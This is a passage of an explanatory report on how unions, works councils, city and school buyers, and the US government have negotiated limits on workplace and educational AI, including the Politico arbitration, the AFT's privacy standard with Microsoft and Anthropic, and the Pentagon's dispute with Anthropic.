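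The contract for CBS News 24/7, the network's streaming service, covers only about 60 people. TheWrap reports that they won it after pledging overwhelmingly to strike and holding a one-day walkout, the first work stoppage at CBS News in decades. The contract's byline clause lets a journalist disown AI-produced work but doesn't stop CBS from publishing it.

The severance clause makes layoffs more expensive, but probably not by enough to prevent many, so it is more useful as compensation than as job protection. If a producer's standard severance is 20 weeks' pay, dismissing the producer because of AI would cost CBS 30 weeks' pay. If software did all of the producer's work at almost no cost, CBS would recover the extra ten weeks' pay within ten weeks. The union would also have to show that AI caused the layoff, which is difficult when a company cuts staff for several reasons.

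### When a person has to check

Unifor (2026), Canada's largest private-sector union, negotiated limits on driver monitoring for school bus drivers at Stock Transportation in Toronto. The company was switching to Samsara, which combines in-vehicle cameras with automated alerts and risk scores. Under the agreement, the company can't discipline drivers based only on these alerts and scores, and someone must investigate and review the footage before it acts. The company also can't store biometric data that would allow facial recognition, and the agreement limits how long it can keep footage and when managers can watch live.

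The requirement to review the footage is important because, without it, an employer could formally comply with a ban on decisions made "solely" by AI by having a manager look at a low score and click "approve". A manager who watches the video may see that the driver braked hard to avoid a cyclist.

San José's tentative agreement with two unions contains the weaker form of this rule. According to World Journal's *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機*, which relays a San José Spotlight report, the city may not hire, dismiss, promote or discipline anyone based on AI software alone. California has passed a "No Robo Bosses" law that bans dismissals and discipline based only on automated systems, according to Newmoney.gr, a Greek business site. Moore and colleagues point out that EU data protection law already restricts workplace decisions made by algorithm alone. Where such a law applies, the contract mainly adds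 the union's ability to file a grievance, which may be quicker than a lawsuit.

### Oakland and the strike threat

In Oakland, California, the union IFPTE Local 21 feared that AI would increase monitoring of city workers and misjudge their performance. It demanded that nobody lose their job or be disciplined because of AI, and that the city give early notice of new tools, explain how they work and negotiate their use. On 22 October 2026, it announced that 94.1% of voting members had authorised a strike. Russell (2026) reported in *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5* that the union then set a date for a one-day strike.

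The union and the city reached a tentative three-year deal before that date. Newmoney.gr reports that employees at risk of losing their positions to automation must get retraining or other duties instead of a layoff notice. This protects current employees, but the city could still shrink a department by leaving posts empty when people retire, which would leave fewer jobs for younger applicants.

The strike threat affected the wider negotiations. *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* (Yassin, 2026) cites several sources who said the city initially offered no cost-of-living raises and wanted workers to pay more towards pensions and health care. The city settled for raises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4%, and dropped the demand for higher contributions. SEIU Local 1021, the city's other large civilian union, obtained the same raises and, on its page *City of Oakland*, credits its own 95% strike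 vote for the agreement.

It is less clear how much pressure it took to win the AI clause. Yassin's account of the deal covers pay and benefits and doesn't mention AI. A city short of money may find it easier to promise retraining than to raise wages, especially if it has no immediate plan to automate anyone's job.

San José's negotiations suggest that this can happen. In August, members of two unions there voted by 97% to authorise a strike, according to IFPTE Local 21's *Thousands of San Jose City Workers Announce Strike Vote Results* (2026). A local labour leader had complained in IFPTE Local 21's *As Negotiations Stall, San Jose City Employees Prepare for Potential Strike* (2026) that the city was introducing AI "without any guardrails". The city had offered raises of 9% over three years, compared with 15% in the previous contract. In the tentative agreement, the unions got their AI clause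 but not all they wanted on pay. The agreement added a one-off payment of 1% of base salary and a possible further 1% raise in the third year.

San Francisco's teachers also won limits on AI as part of a larger settlement, after a four-day strike in February 2026. Truthout's *San Francisco Teachers Win Big, Ending City’s First Educator Strike in Decades* (2026) describes fully funded family health care as the teachers' main demand. None of these strikes or strike votes was about AI alone, so they can't show how hard workers would fight for an AI clause if it meant giving up a raise.

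A transit union in Columbus, Ohio, has a much stronger term. Its 2024 contract lets it veto any plan to bring autonomous vehicles into the Central Ohio Transit Authority's services, according to Newmoney.gr. The Oakland clause, by contrast, applies only once the city has decided to automate. A veto on driverless buses is also easier to enforce than one on office software, because anyone can see whether a bus has a driver.

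### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

That year, Politico introduced two AI products without following these rules. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the Democratic convention in August and the vice-presidential debate in October. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words, which cited articles by Politico's reporters. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, before Politico used Live Summaries for the debate.

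The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico had given the union no notice of either product and no opportunity to bargain over them. It had displayed Live Summaries prominently on its home page without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. It had also published the reports without editorial review, despite what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". The clause applied even though software produced the work and Politico's journalists neither wrote nor edited it.

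The two sides then negotiated a remedy in which Politico agreed, in May 2026, to close Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These accounts come from the winning side, but Politico did not dispute the ruling. Its chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract, in a statement printed in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

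The Politico case is strong evidence that a union can change how a deployer uses AI. Politico withdrew a product it was selling to subscribers, and an arbitrator's decision links the withdrawal to the contract. The remedy has no end date, but reaching it took about 21 months from the first grievances, and a newsroom can launch several AI products in that time. The settlement covers two products, and Politico can still introduce others after giving notice and bargaining.

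Politico's broader plans for AI did not change much either. The same statement to staff said the company "must adapt quickly" and promised further experiments. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, had licensed its journalism to OpenAI in December 2023 and gained the right to use OpenAI's technology in its newsrooms. The Politico case had no reported effect on that agreement or on any developer's model.

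### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, much of workers' influence over workplace software comes from the law. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there except senior managers, whether or not they belong to a union. On certain subjects the council has a right of co-determination, so the employer can't act without its agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with members from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

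One of these subjects is technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The statute refers to devices "designed" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. That interpretation covers much modern software, since most business systems record who did what and when. Since 2021, it has also been easier for works councils to get paid expert help when they assess AI.

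In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered whether this right covered ChatGPT. A medical technology manufacturer had published guidelines allowing employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Employees used ChatGPT in a web browser with private accounts and paid any charges themselves. The group works council asked for an urgent order to stop this until the company had negotiated with it.

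The court refused the works council's request. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The browser could also record their activity, but the company already had an agreement with the council on browsers. The council also invoked its right to a say in rules on workplace conduct. The court held that guidelines on using ChatGPT concerned how employees did their work, which management can decide alone.

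The result would probably have been different if the company had bought business accounts and could view the prompts, because ChatGPT would then have been capable of monitoring employees. Most large employers prefer business accounts because they offer better control over confidential data. An insurer that bought them for its German claims handlers would therefore need an agreement with the works council, which could insist on limits on how the insurer uses the logs. The council has less power over a tool that changes the work or threatens jobs but records nothing about individual employees.

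### The French consultation duty

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before introducing new technology. The committee has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. Management can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative. The committee's power comes from the rule that management may not begin until the consultation is over.

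In February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, applied this rule to a company that had shown its committee several new tools with AI functions in early 2024. The company started a pilot before the committee had given its opinion. It argued that the pilot was only an experiment, but the employees concerned had already been using the tools, at least in part, for months. The judge decided that the company had begun to introduce the technology and suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation. The company also had to pay the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

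The French committee won even though its right looks weaker. Its opinion isn't binding, while a German works council can hold up a project until it agrees or a conciliation board decides. But the French duty to consult covers new technology in general, so the committee did not have to prove that the tools could monitor anyone. The Hamburg council lost because the right it relied on covers only tools that can monitor employees, and ChatGPT used through private accounts didn't qualify.

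The facts also differed. The French company had chosen the tools and was introducing them for its staff, while the German company only allowed employees to use a service they accessed on their own. A French employer could argue that allowing use doesn't count as introducing a tool, but this would be a weak argument if it issued guidelines and encouraged staff to follow them. Both rulings came in urgent proceedings at first instance, so neither binds other courts.

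The Nanterre order gave the employees time and information but not a veto. An employer that consults properly can deploy the tools unchanged two months later. The committee may still get changes during those two months, especially if its expert finds a problem that management would rather fix before the launch.

### Does consultation make a difference?

The largest survey on AI and consultation is the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023), which covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. About four in five of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and about three in five said they enjoyed their work more. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to report good effects on performance and working conditions.

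This is a correlation, and it has other plausible explanations. Employers who consult their staff may also train them better, pay them more or choose better software. Workers who trust their employer may give more positive answers to every question. The OECD ran the survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its results concern older and narrower kinds of AI.

Studies of works councils and technology have reached different results. Using a 2016 survey of German workplaces, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that those with a works council had significantly less digital technology than comparable ones without. The relationship reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because works councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to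 use advanced technologies such as robots and data analytics. They also compared workplaces just above and below the size at which the law provides for representation, which makes better management a less likely explanation for the result. These studies are evidence against the claim that representation generally blocks new technology, but they don't show how it affects the adoption of frontier AI.

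The best causal evidence comes from Finland and isn't about AI. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared how companies above and below that threshold changed after the law. Productivity and company survival rose slightly. The paper found at most small improvements in job security, health and wages, and no effect on how many workers quit. Interviews suggested that the law helped workers and employers share information but gave workers little extra power.

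Finnish representatives had seats but usually no veto, so the result is most relevant to consultation duties like the French one, and it is a reason not to expect much from consultation alone. It is less relevant to a German works council's right to block monitoring, or to a union that can strike.

Call centres are useful for studying job quality because companies have closely measured and monitored staff there for decades. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) surveyed unionised call-centre workers and found that those whose unions had more influence over monitoring tended to be less emotionally exhausted. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) describe cases in Germany and Norway where worker representatives used co-determination and data protection law to restrict how managers used performance data. These cases help explain how representation could improve jobs, but a few well-organised workplaces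 can't show how often it does.

Nobody has tested the effects of consultation as rigorously as the effects of AI assistants themselves. In the best-known study of generative AI in customer service, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Because the agents got access at different times, the study is good evidence that the tool caused the gain. A similar study of consultation could compare call centres that negotiate over an assistant before its launch with others that simply receive it. There is also no study of comparable quality showing that consultation reduces AI-related layoffs. The clauses in Oakland and at CBS are too new to show this, and employers who sign them may differ from those who refuse.

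### The cost of waiting

Employers object that notice and bargaining slow them down while competitors without unions can act at once, and the delay can lose them real savings in staff time. Suppose an AI tool would save each of an insurer's 200 claims handlers half an hour a day. If a 60-day notice period delayed the tool for its full length, about 43 working days, the insurer would miss out on saving about 4,300 hours of work.

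But the insurer loses that time only if the tool is otherwise ready. Most large companies spend weeks on contracts, security checks and training before they introduce new software, and they can notify the union when that process starts. Politico would have had to wait at least 60 days for each of its products. Instead, it paid to build them and then to arbitrate, and ended up with neither product. Consultation might also have caught the errors before subscribers did.

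German employers also normally pay for experts and conciliation boards, a cost that a large insurer can absorb more easily than a company with 60 employees. If a works council uses its right over monitoring to obtain concessions on something unrelated, such as overtime, the employer may have to concede more than is needed to protect employees' data. The German finding that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology fits employers' complaints about delay, but it could also mean that the councils stopped some purchases that were not worth making.

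The objection is harder to answer for hosted models, because a developer may update one several times a year without asking the employer. If every update required a new 60-day notice, the insurer could spend most of the year in consultation over a tool it already used. If updates never required notice, a model that had only drafted letters could begin to rank claims handlers by speed without any new talks. A union and an employer can avoid both problems by agreeing to reopen talks when an update gives the tool new tasks, collects new data about staff or removes a human check. The employer would still need the developer to tell it what each update changes.

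## What schools and cities can obtain as buyers

An employer that needs to know what each update changes can use the purchase contract to require the supplier to tell it. Any buyer can ask for this information, even without a legal right to it, because the supplier wants the sale. Public buyers have extra reasons to ask, because they spend taxpayers' money and often choose software for people who can't choose for themselves, such as schoolchildren.

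### What to ask for, and when

Public bodies buy through a formal process called procurement. Suppose a school district wants an AI tool that drafts lesson plans and suggests essay grades. The district can make demands at five stages of this process.

| Stage | What the district can demand | What weakens the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Conditions that every bidder must meet, such as no training on students' essays | Staff may not know what to ask for |
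| Selection | Test results, answers to written questions, a trial on the district's own material | Vendors may call the answers confidential |
| Contract | Ownership of data, control over new features, deadlines for repairs, damages | The vendor may offer only its standard terms |
| Monitoring | Error reports, notice of changes, a right to audit | Somebody has to read the reports and run the audit |
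| Renewal or exit | Better terms, a copy of the district's data, departure without a fee | There may be no good alternative |

The district has the most bargaining power just before it signs. Several vendors may still be competing, and no teacher depends on the tool yet. A year later, teachers will have stored their lesson plans in it and built their routines around it, so switching would be harder. If the district forgot to ask for something, it may have to wait until renewal to get it.

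How the district scores the bids also matters. Suppose it gives price 40 points out of 100 and data protection 5. A vendor that refuses to answer any question about data loses at most 5 points, and can make them up with a lower price. If the district instead makes the ban on training a condition of bidding, a vendor that refuses the ban can't win by lowering its price.

### How seven cities buy AI

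For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities used AI they had bought, and five could not build their own.

For large purchases, the cities generally followed a careful procedure. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then invited the best three vendors to give a demonstration. But the cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. When problems appeared later, several employees regretted terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching a vendor, then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

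Many AI tools never go through this procedure. Cities let staff buy cheap items with a government payment card, on the assumption that expensive purchases carry the most risk. If the limit is $10,000 and an AI subscription costs $20 a month, a department could buy a year's access for 40 people for $9,600. The city would then be using the tool on the vendor's standard terms, and its technology office might not know. Free tools and donations can also escape review. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that might have passed residents' information to its vendor.

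Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves time, but the adopting city often gets no chance to add terms about AI.

The rules vary a good deal. An IT director whom the paper calls Adrian said there was little oversight, or even knowledge, of what departments bought below the limit. In another city, anything involving a vendor, including donations, went through a central review.

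Even when a city reviews a tool, the vendor knows much more about it. Staff at one city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would invent facts, and vendors tended not to volunteer such information. One privacy manager said her department asked vendors for performance figures but could not tell whether the figures it received were good.

Vendors often refused to tell cities what data a model had learned from or how accurate it was for different demographic groups, citing intellectual property. Some would not let cities opt out of new AI features or keep their data out of training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities relied on office software with AI features so deeply embedded that they struggled to switch them off.

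It mattered whether the city's reviewer could block a purchase. Rebecca, another pseudonymous official, worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance data was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere had no veto, and Johnson and colleagues report that many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A city council can fix this without the vendor's cooperation by giving its reviewers the authority to reject purchases.

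The researchers interviewed only 19 employees, whom they found through personal contacts, and no vendors. Ten of the employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, which probably have more bargaining power than a small town. The conclusion that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process rests on what employees told the researchers, not on a count of purchases. The interviews are good evidence that these gaps exist but weaker evidence of how common they are.

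### Shared templates and joint purchases

Local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which San José helps lead, so that no city would have to work out its demands alone. The coalition publishes a fact sheet for vendors to describe how they trained and tested a system, and a vendor agreement that cities can attach to a contract. The agreement requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit performance.

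There is little evidence that these documents have changed vendors' terms. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them, and vendors often declined to complete the fact sheet. Some vendors cooperated. One autonomous drone vendor disclosed where its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep staff from using the drones there. This made the city's use of the drones safer without changing the product.

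The coalition is closer to a network than to a coalition by Emerson's definition, because each member still negotiates for itself. A vendor that dislikes a clause can hope the next city will leave it out. The templates also don't help with a $20 subscription that nobody negotiates. Piggybacking could still spread good terms if the first city negotiated them and the vendor had to offer everyone else the same contract.

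The University of California's campuses used to pay for their own ChatGPT licences under a looser agreement from 2024. In November 2026, the university agreed as a single customer to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year for access across all ten campuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). Its president, James Milliken, said this would lower costs and protect data better. The fee would come to $4 a year for each of 300,000 people, although it covers only basic models. A large university can also offer OpenAI access to many students, which the company presumably wants.

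The faculty who would teach with these tools had much less influence. Their leaders learned of the pending deal on 21 October and asked for a delay, but the university went ahead. Milliken replied that nobody would have to use the tools.

A single school district can get terms on how its data is used, too. The school district in Boise, Idaho, plans to give staff ChatGPT in spring 2027, and KIVI's *From teacher workloads to student work, Boise schools navigate AI* reports that privacy was a major part of the district's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says it won't train models on what staff enter. But it already promises this to business and education customers by default, so the district's bargaining may have added little on this point.

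### School bans

By the autumn of 2026, several of the largest US school districts had decided to keep generative AI away from many of their students. New York City announced a one-year moratorium in September. It covers nearly 600,000 students through eighth grade, according to *Why New York schools are pushing back against Google's AI* in The Indian Express. High school students may use AI only in approved programmes, and the city bans students in every grade from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

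Los Angeles is blocking generative AI on district devices for all grades in the 2026–27 school year, which affects an estimated 378,000 students. Chicago has blocked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other outside tools since December 2025, and allows only services it has vetted. Miami-Dade, by contrast, has begun offering Gemini to about 100,000 high school students, according to UA.News' *Google ties US schools’ access to search to AI Overviews*, which cites a Fortune report.

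The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, had campaigned for limits of this kind. In May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on screens up to second grade, student-facing AI in elementary schools, and companion chatbots for anyone under 16. District bans on AI made the union more useful to AI companies, because a district can later lift its ban and will probably want to know what its teachers think.

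### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

The AFT had already set up the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York in July 2025, a five-year, $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive. Teachers design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025).

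The academy also wrote privacy and safety rules for companies that wanted to work in schools. In May 2026, Weingarten said the companies were slow to sign up because they would have to change their products (Education Week, 2026).

Microsoft was the first to sign, announcing its agreement on 9 September with the AFT and the United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's 200,000-member New York City affiliate, after what the AFT called months of intense negotiations. Anthropic followed on 10 November with an agreement for Claude for Teachers. It launched this version of Claude in July and offers it free to verified schoolteachers for at least the first year. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's agreement as mirroring Microsoft's, with a narrower scope.

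The rules are in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The version Microsoft signed is 31 pages long.

**Training data.** A company may not use data from students, teachers or schools to train, test or improve an AI model, even after removing names. The ban never expires and includes data the company collected before signing. As a safety exception, the company may process the minimum data needed to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming or a security breach, and may use that data to improve the safety filter. It must show that any such use qualifies. The company may also use de-identified technical data about how its products run to fix faults and improve those products, but not to train generative models or profile students.

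**Tracking.** The standard prohibits continuous location tracking, keystroke logging, attention monitoring, long-term profiles and biometrics such as face recognition, unless a school district approves them in writing. The AFT therefore overstated the protection when it announced that students "can never be tracked". Microsoft also obtained an exemption for two products that coach students in public speaking.

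The standard bars products from making decisions about students or teachers unless a person can review or approve them. It also forbids specific uses, including grading without human review and automated decisions on discipline or class placement. However, the academy promises only to teach educators to avoid these uses. The software doesn't have to prevent them, so a teacher could still accept 30 suggested grades without reading the essays.

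**Product changes.** When a company adds a feature that collects new data or acts on its own, it must notify the district and let the district manage the settings. Features that take actions for students outside the company's own systems, such as sending a message or buying something, must be off until an administrator enables them. These rules address much of the problem that updates cause for employers and unions. The timing of notice is unclear, however, because a checklist at the end mentions "required 30-day notices", while the rule leaves notice to each district's existing agreement.

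**Deletion.** Districts can export their data at any time and set how long the company keeps it. Once a district orders deletion, the company has a loose limit of 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. By comparison, Anthropic promises on its *Claude for Teachers* help page to delete its copies within 30 days if a district leaves, unless the law requires it to keep them.

The company must report a data breach within 72 hours. A district that has adopted the standard can end its contract over a serious violation that the company fails to fix, and can seek damages. The academy can expel the company from the standard and announce the expulsion.

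### How a union got terms that districts can enforce

Microsoft and Anthropic don't employ the teachers, so they had no legal duty to bargain with the union. Pressian, a South Korean news site, points out that the agreements are therefore not collective agreements under labour law, although they are worded like them.

The union used two contracts instead. In the first, the company promises the academy that it will offer the standard's protections to any US school district that asks. The second is the district's own licence, to which the district adds the protections, as an addendum if it likes. It can then enforce them without the union. This works like piggybacking, except that the first contract exists so that others can copy its terms. A district with one part-time lawyer can get the same protections as New York City without negotiating them.

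Accounts differ on whether districts must act to get the protections. *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would apply from 1 November to every district the company works with, whether or not the district acted. But the standard refers to customers who have "opted in", and Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, describes the protections as available for districts to add. Education Week reported in November that both companies' agreements cover existing contracts but that districts must opt in for future ones. A district that wants to rely on the terms in court should have them written into its contract.

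The union could not strike against Microsoft, but it could offer access to teachers and a public endorsement. Only companies that meet the standard can serve the academy, which plans to train hundreds of thousands of teachers. The endorsement also confers the kind of status that Emerson had in mind, which is valuable to an AI company that parents distrust. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, said that Anthropic could help teachers only if teachers, students and schools trusted it.

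The bans probably made that endorsement more valuable. Smith signed within days of New York's announcement. But the talks had begun months earlier, so the moratorium can't be the only reason Microsoft agreed.

It is hard to tell how much the companies gave up. Microsoft describes the commitments as principles it has long championed. Anthropic had already promised, when it launched *Claude for Teachers* in July, never to train its models on teachers' conversations, and had said it was working with the AFT on standards. On training data, then, the main gain from the agreements is that they turned promises the companies could revise into obligations a district can sue over.

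Other terms probably cost Microsoft more. It has to fund an independent study of how its school products perform for different groups of students, and has no say over who conducts the study or what they publish. It also agreed to defend the AFT and the academy if a school or user sues them over Microsoft's products.

The union gained rules it had largely written itself and an example to show legislators and other companies. It also takes money for its academy from the companies it negotiates with, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center criticised Weingarten for supporting the launch of Claude for Teachers while Anthropic encouraged teachers to upload student rosters and attendance data. In August, Anthropic clarified that uploading student work might break the federal law on student records unless the district approved it, according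 to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*.

Despite the money, the union supported restrictions that hurt its partners' sales. Michael Mulgrew, who heads the New York affiliate, signed up to the Microsoft deal and still backs the city's moratorium.

### What the agreements leave out

Claude for Teachers has no tools for students, so Anthropic's agreement can't protect a child who uses AI in class. The agreement also may not cover products that other companies build on Claude. A district that buys a Claude-based homework tutor from a start-up has to negotiate with the start-up.

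The standard applies only to AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general office, search and communication software, even when a school uses it. A student who uses an AI feature in an ordinary word processor may therefore have less protection than one who uses a reading tutor from the same company. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had trouble with this kind of embedded feature.

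Free accounts may create another gap. A teacher can sign up for Claude for Teachers individually and get Anthropic's educator terms, but the standard's remedies are for an educational body that licenses the product. A district without an Anthropic contract seems to have no agreement to which it could add the protections.

Enforcement could also be slow. A company must fix a violation within a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances", and the academy can't expel it for not having finished if it is working diligently on the problem. The academy or a district can still ask a court for an urgent order to prevent serious harm. Mother Jones asked Smith twice what would happen if Microsoft failed to comply. He said that the remedies were in each district's contract and could vary, and that most customers would rather have a problem fixed than spend time with lawyers. This is probably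 true of a minor fault, but it is less reassuring if a company has trained a model on children's essays, because the company can't easily remove what the model has learned.

The exception for technical data carries a different risk, that students might be identified from it. Sparks cites research in which AI models identified people in supposedly anonymous data by combining background details and writing style, although no study has tested this with student data.

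Each agreement also lasts only two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice. Terms that a district has already put into its own contract should survive, but the company might no longer offer them to districts that waited.

In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, praised the deal's limits on data but said it avoided the most important question, whether students should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. It also argues that schools cannot enforce such a contract, and that Congress and the states should pass rules that attorneys general and families can enforce.

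The unions agree with much of this. Weingarten defended the deal by saying that nobody else, including the federal government, had stepped in, and she hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law", according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). Mulgrew said the standard began to level the playing field for schools, but he too wants federal rules. He has also proposed that trained teachers examine AI products before the city considers lifting its moratorium.

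Fairplay is right about enforcement. A district that can't monitor its software won't discover most violations, however good its contract is. But the standard reduces the monitoring a district has to do by requiring outside security tests and, on request, an annual signed statement about training data. Fairplay's other worry, that legislators will treat the deal as a substitute for law, is harder to assess. Companies could cite the agreements as proof that they don't need regulation, but legislators could instead copy the terms into law, since two large companies have already accepted them.

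### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI helped to fund the academy but had not signed the standard by 10 November, when talks were continuing. Weingarten said in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to make this kind of agreement. OpenAI's deal with Boise shows that it can sell to schools without such an agreement, which weakens the union's position. If more districts made the standard a condition of bidding, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to sign.

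The AFT has no agreement with Google, whose terms for schools show what a supplier can do when its customers can't easily leave. In August 2026, Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many younger students who use Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. After an outcry, it announced on 3 November that Gemini and Search would be off by default for school accounts from early 2027, and that administrators could turn each on separately. But Goldstein and Singer reported in *Google will turn off search for schools in US that reject AI* that Google won't separate Search from the AI-generated answers it displays, so a school that wants to block those answers has to give up Google Search.

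Google agreed to change the default, which would affect deployment in schools across the country, but the change has not yet taken effect. Google attributes the change to feedback from educators, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026). By the end of November, Google had not changed its policy on AI answers in Search, although New York, Los Angeles and Chicago had all approached it about the policy. More than 540 Google employees and contractors had also signed a petition for a version of Search without generative AI, according to Black Enterprise's *Google Faces Backlash Over AI Restrictions In Schools* (2026).

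Schools depend on Google for much more than Search. In 2016, its Chromebooks made up 58% of the mobile computers shipped to US schools. Many schools also use its email and document software, and students sign in to hundreds of educational apps with their Google accounts. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using a monopoly in search to coerce schools. Google replied that the new settings give schools more choice.

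Google may also have a legal reason to refuse schools an off switch for AI answers in Search. Publishers have sued Google over the answers, and in September a judge dismissed one of the cases because the publisher had not proved that Search and the AI answers were separate products. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, suggested in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that an off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not fully convinced but did not rule it out. If Pizzo is right, the switch could cost Google far more than its school business is worth, and pressure from districts alone is unlikely to persuade Google to offer it.

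Chicago's school system has said it will consider other search tools if Google doesn't offer a separate switch. A large district can probably manage such a change, but Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for children, warned that smaller districts may not have the staff to develop workarounds.

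## The United States government as a buyer

The US government has much more power over a supplier than Chicago's schools, which can stop using Google Search but can't stop anyone else from using it. Thousands of companies depend on the government's contracts and follow its rules about whose products they may use. It can also exclude a supplier on security grounds, a legal power no school district has. In 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used that power against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military may do with an AI model.

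### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the history of the dispute.

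That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets a buyer use a model for any legal purpose regardless of the developer's usage policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services. This changed the Pentagon's demands on all its AI vendors at once, whereas a city has to negotiate such terms with one vendor at a time.

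The Pentagon also began to doubt Anthropic as a supplier. After the US captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, officials learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with another of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

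On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. He also mentioned the opposite approach of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

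Anthropic refused, and about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed two formal designations, each under a different law. Two days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

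More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. When a school district bans a chatbot, by contrast, the developer loses only that district's business.

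### Two laws and two courts

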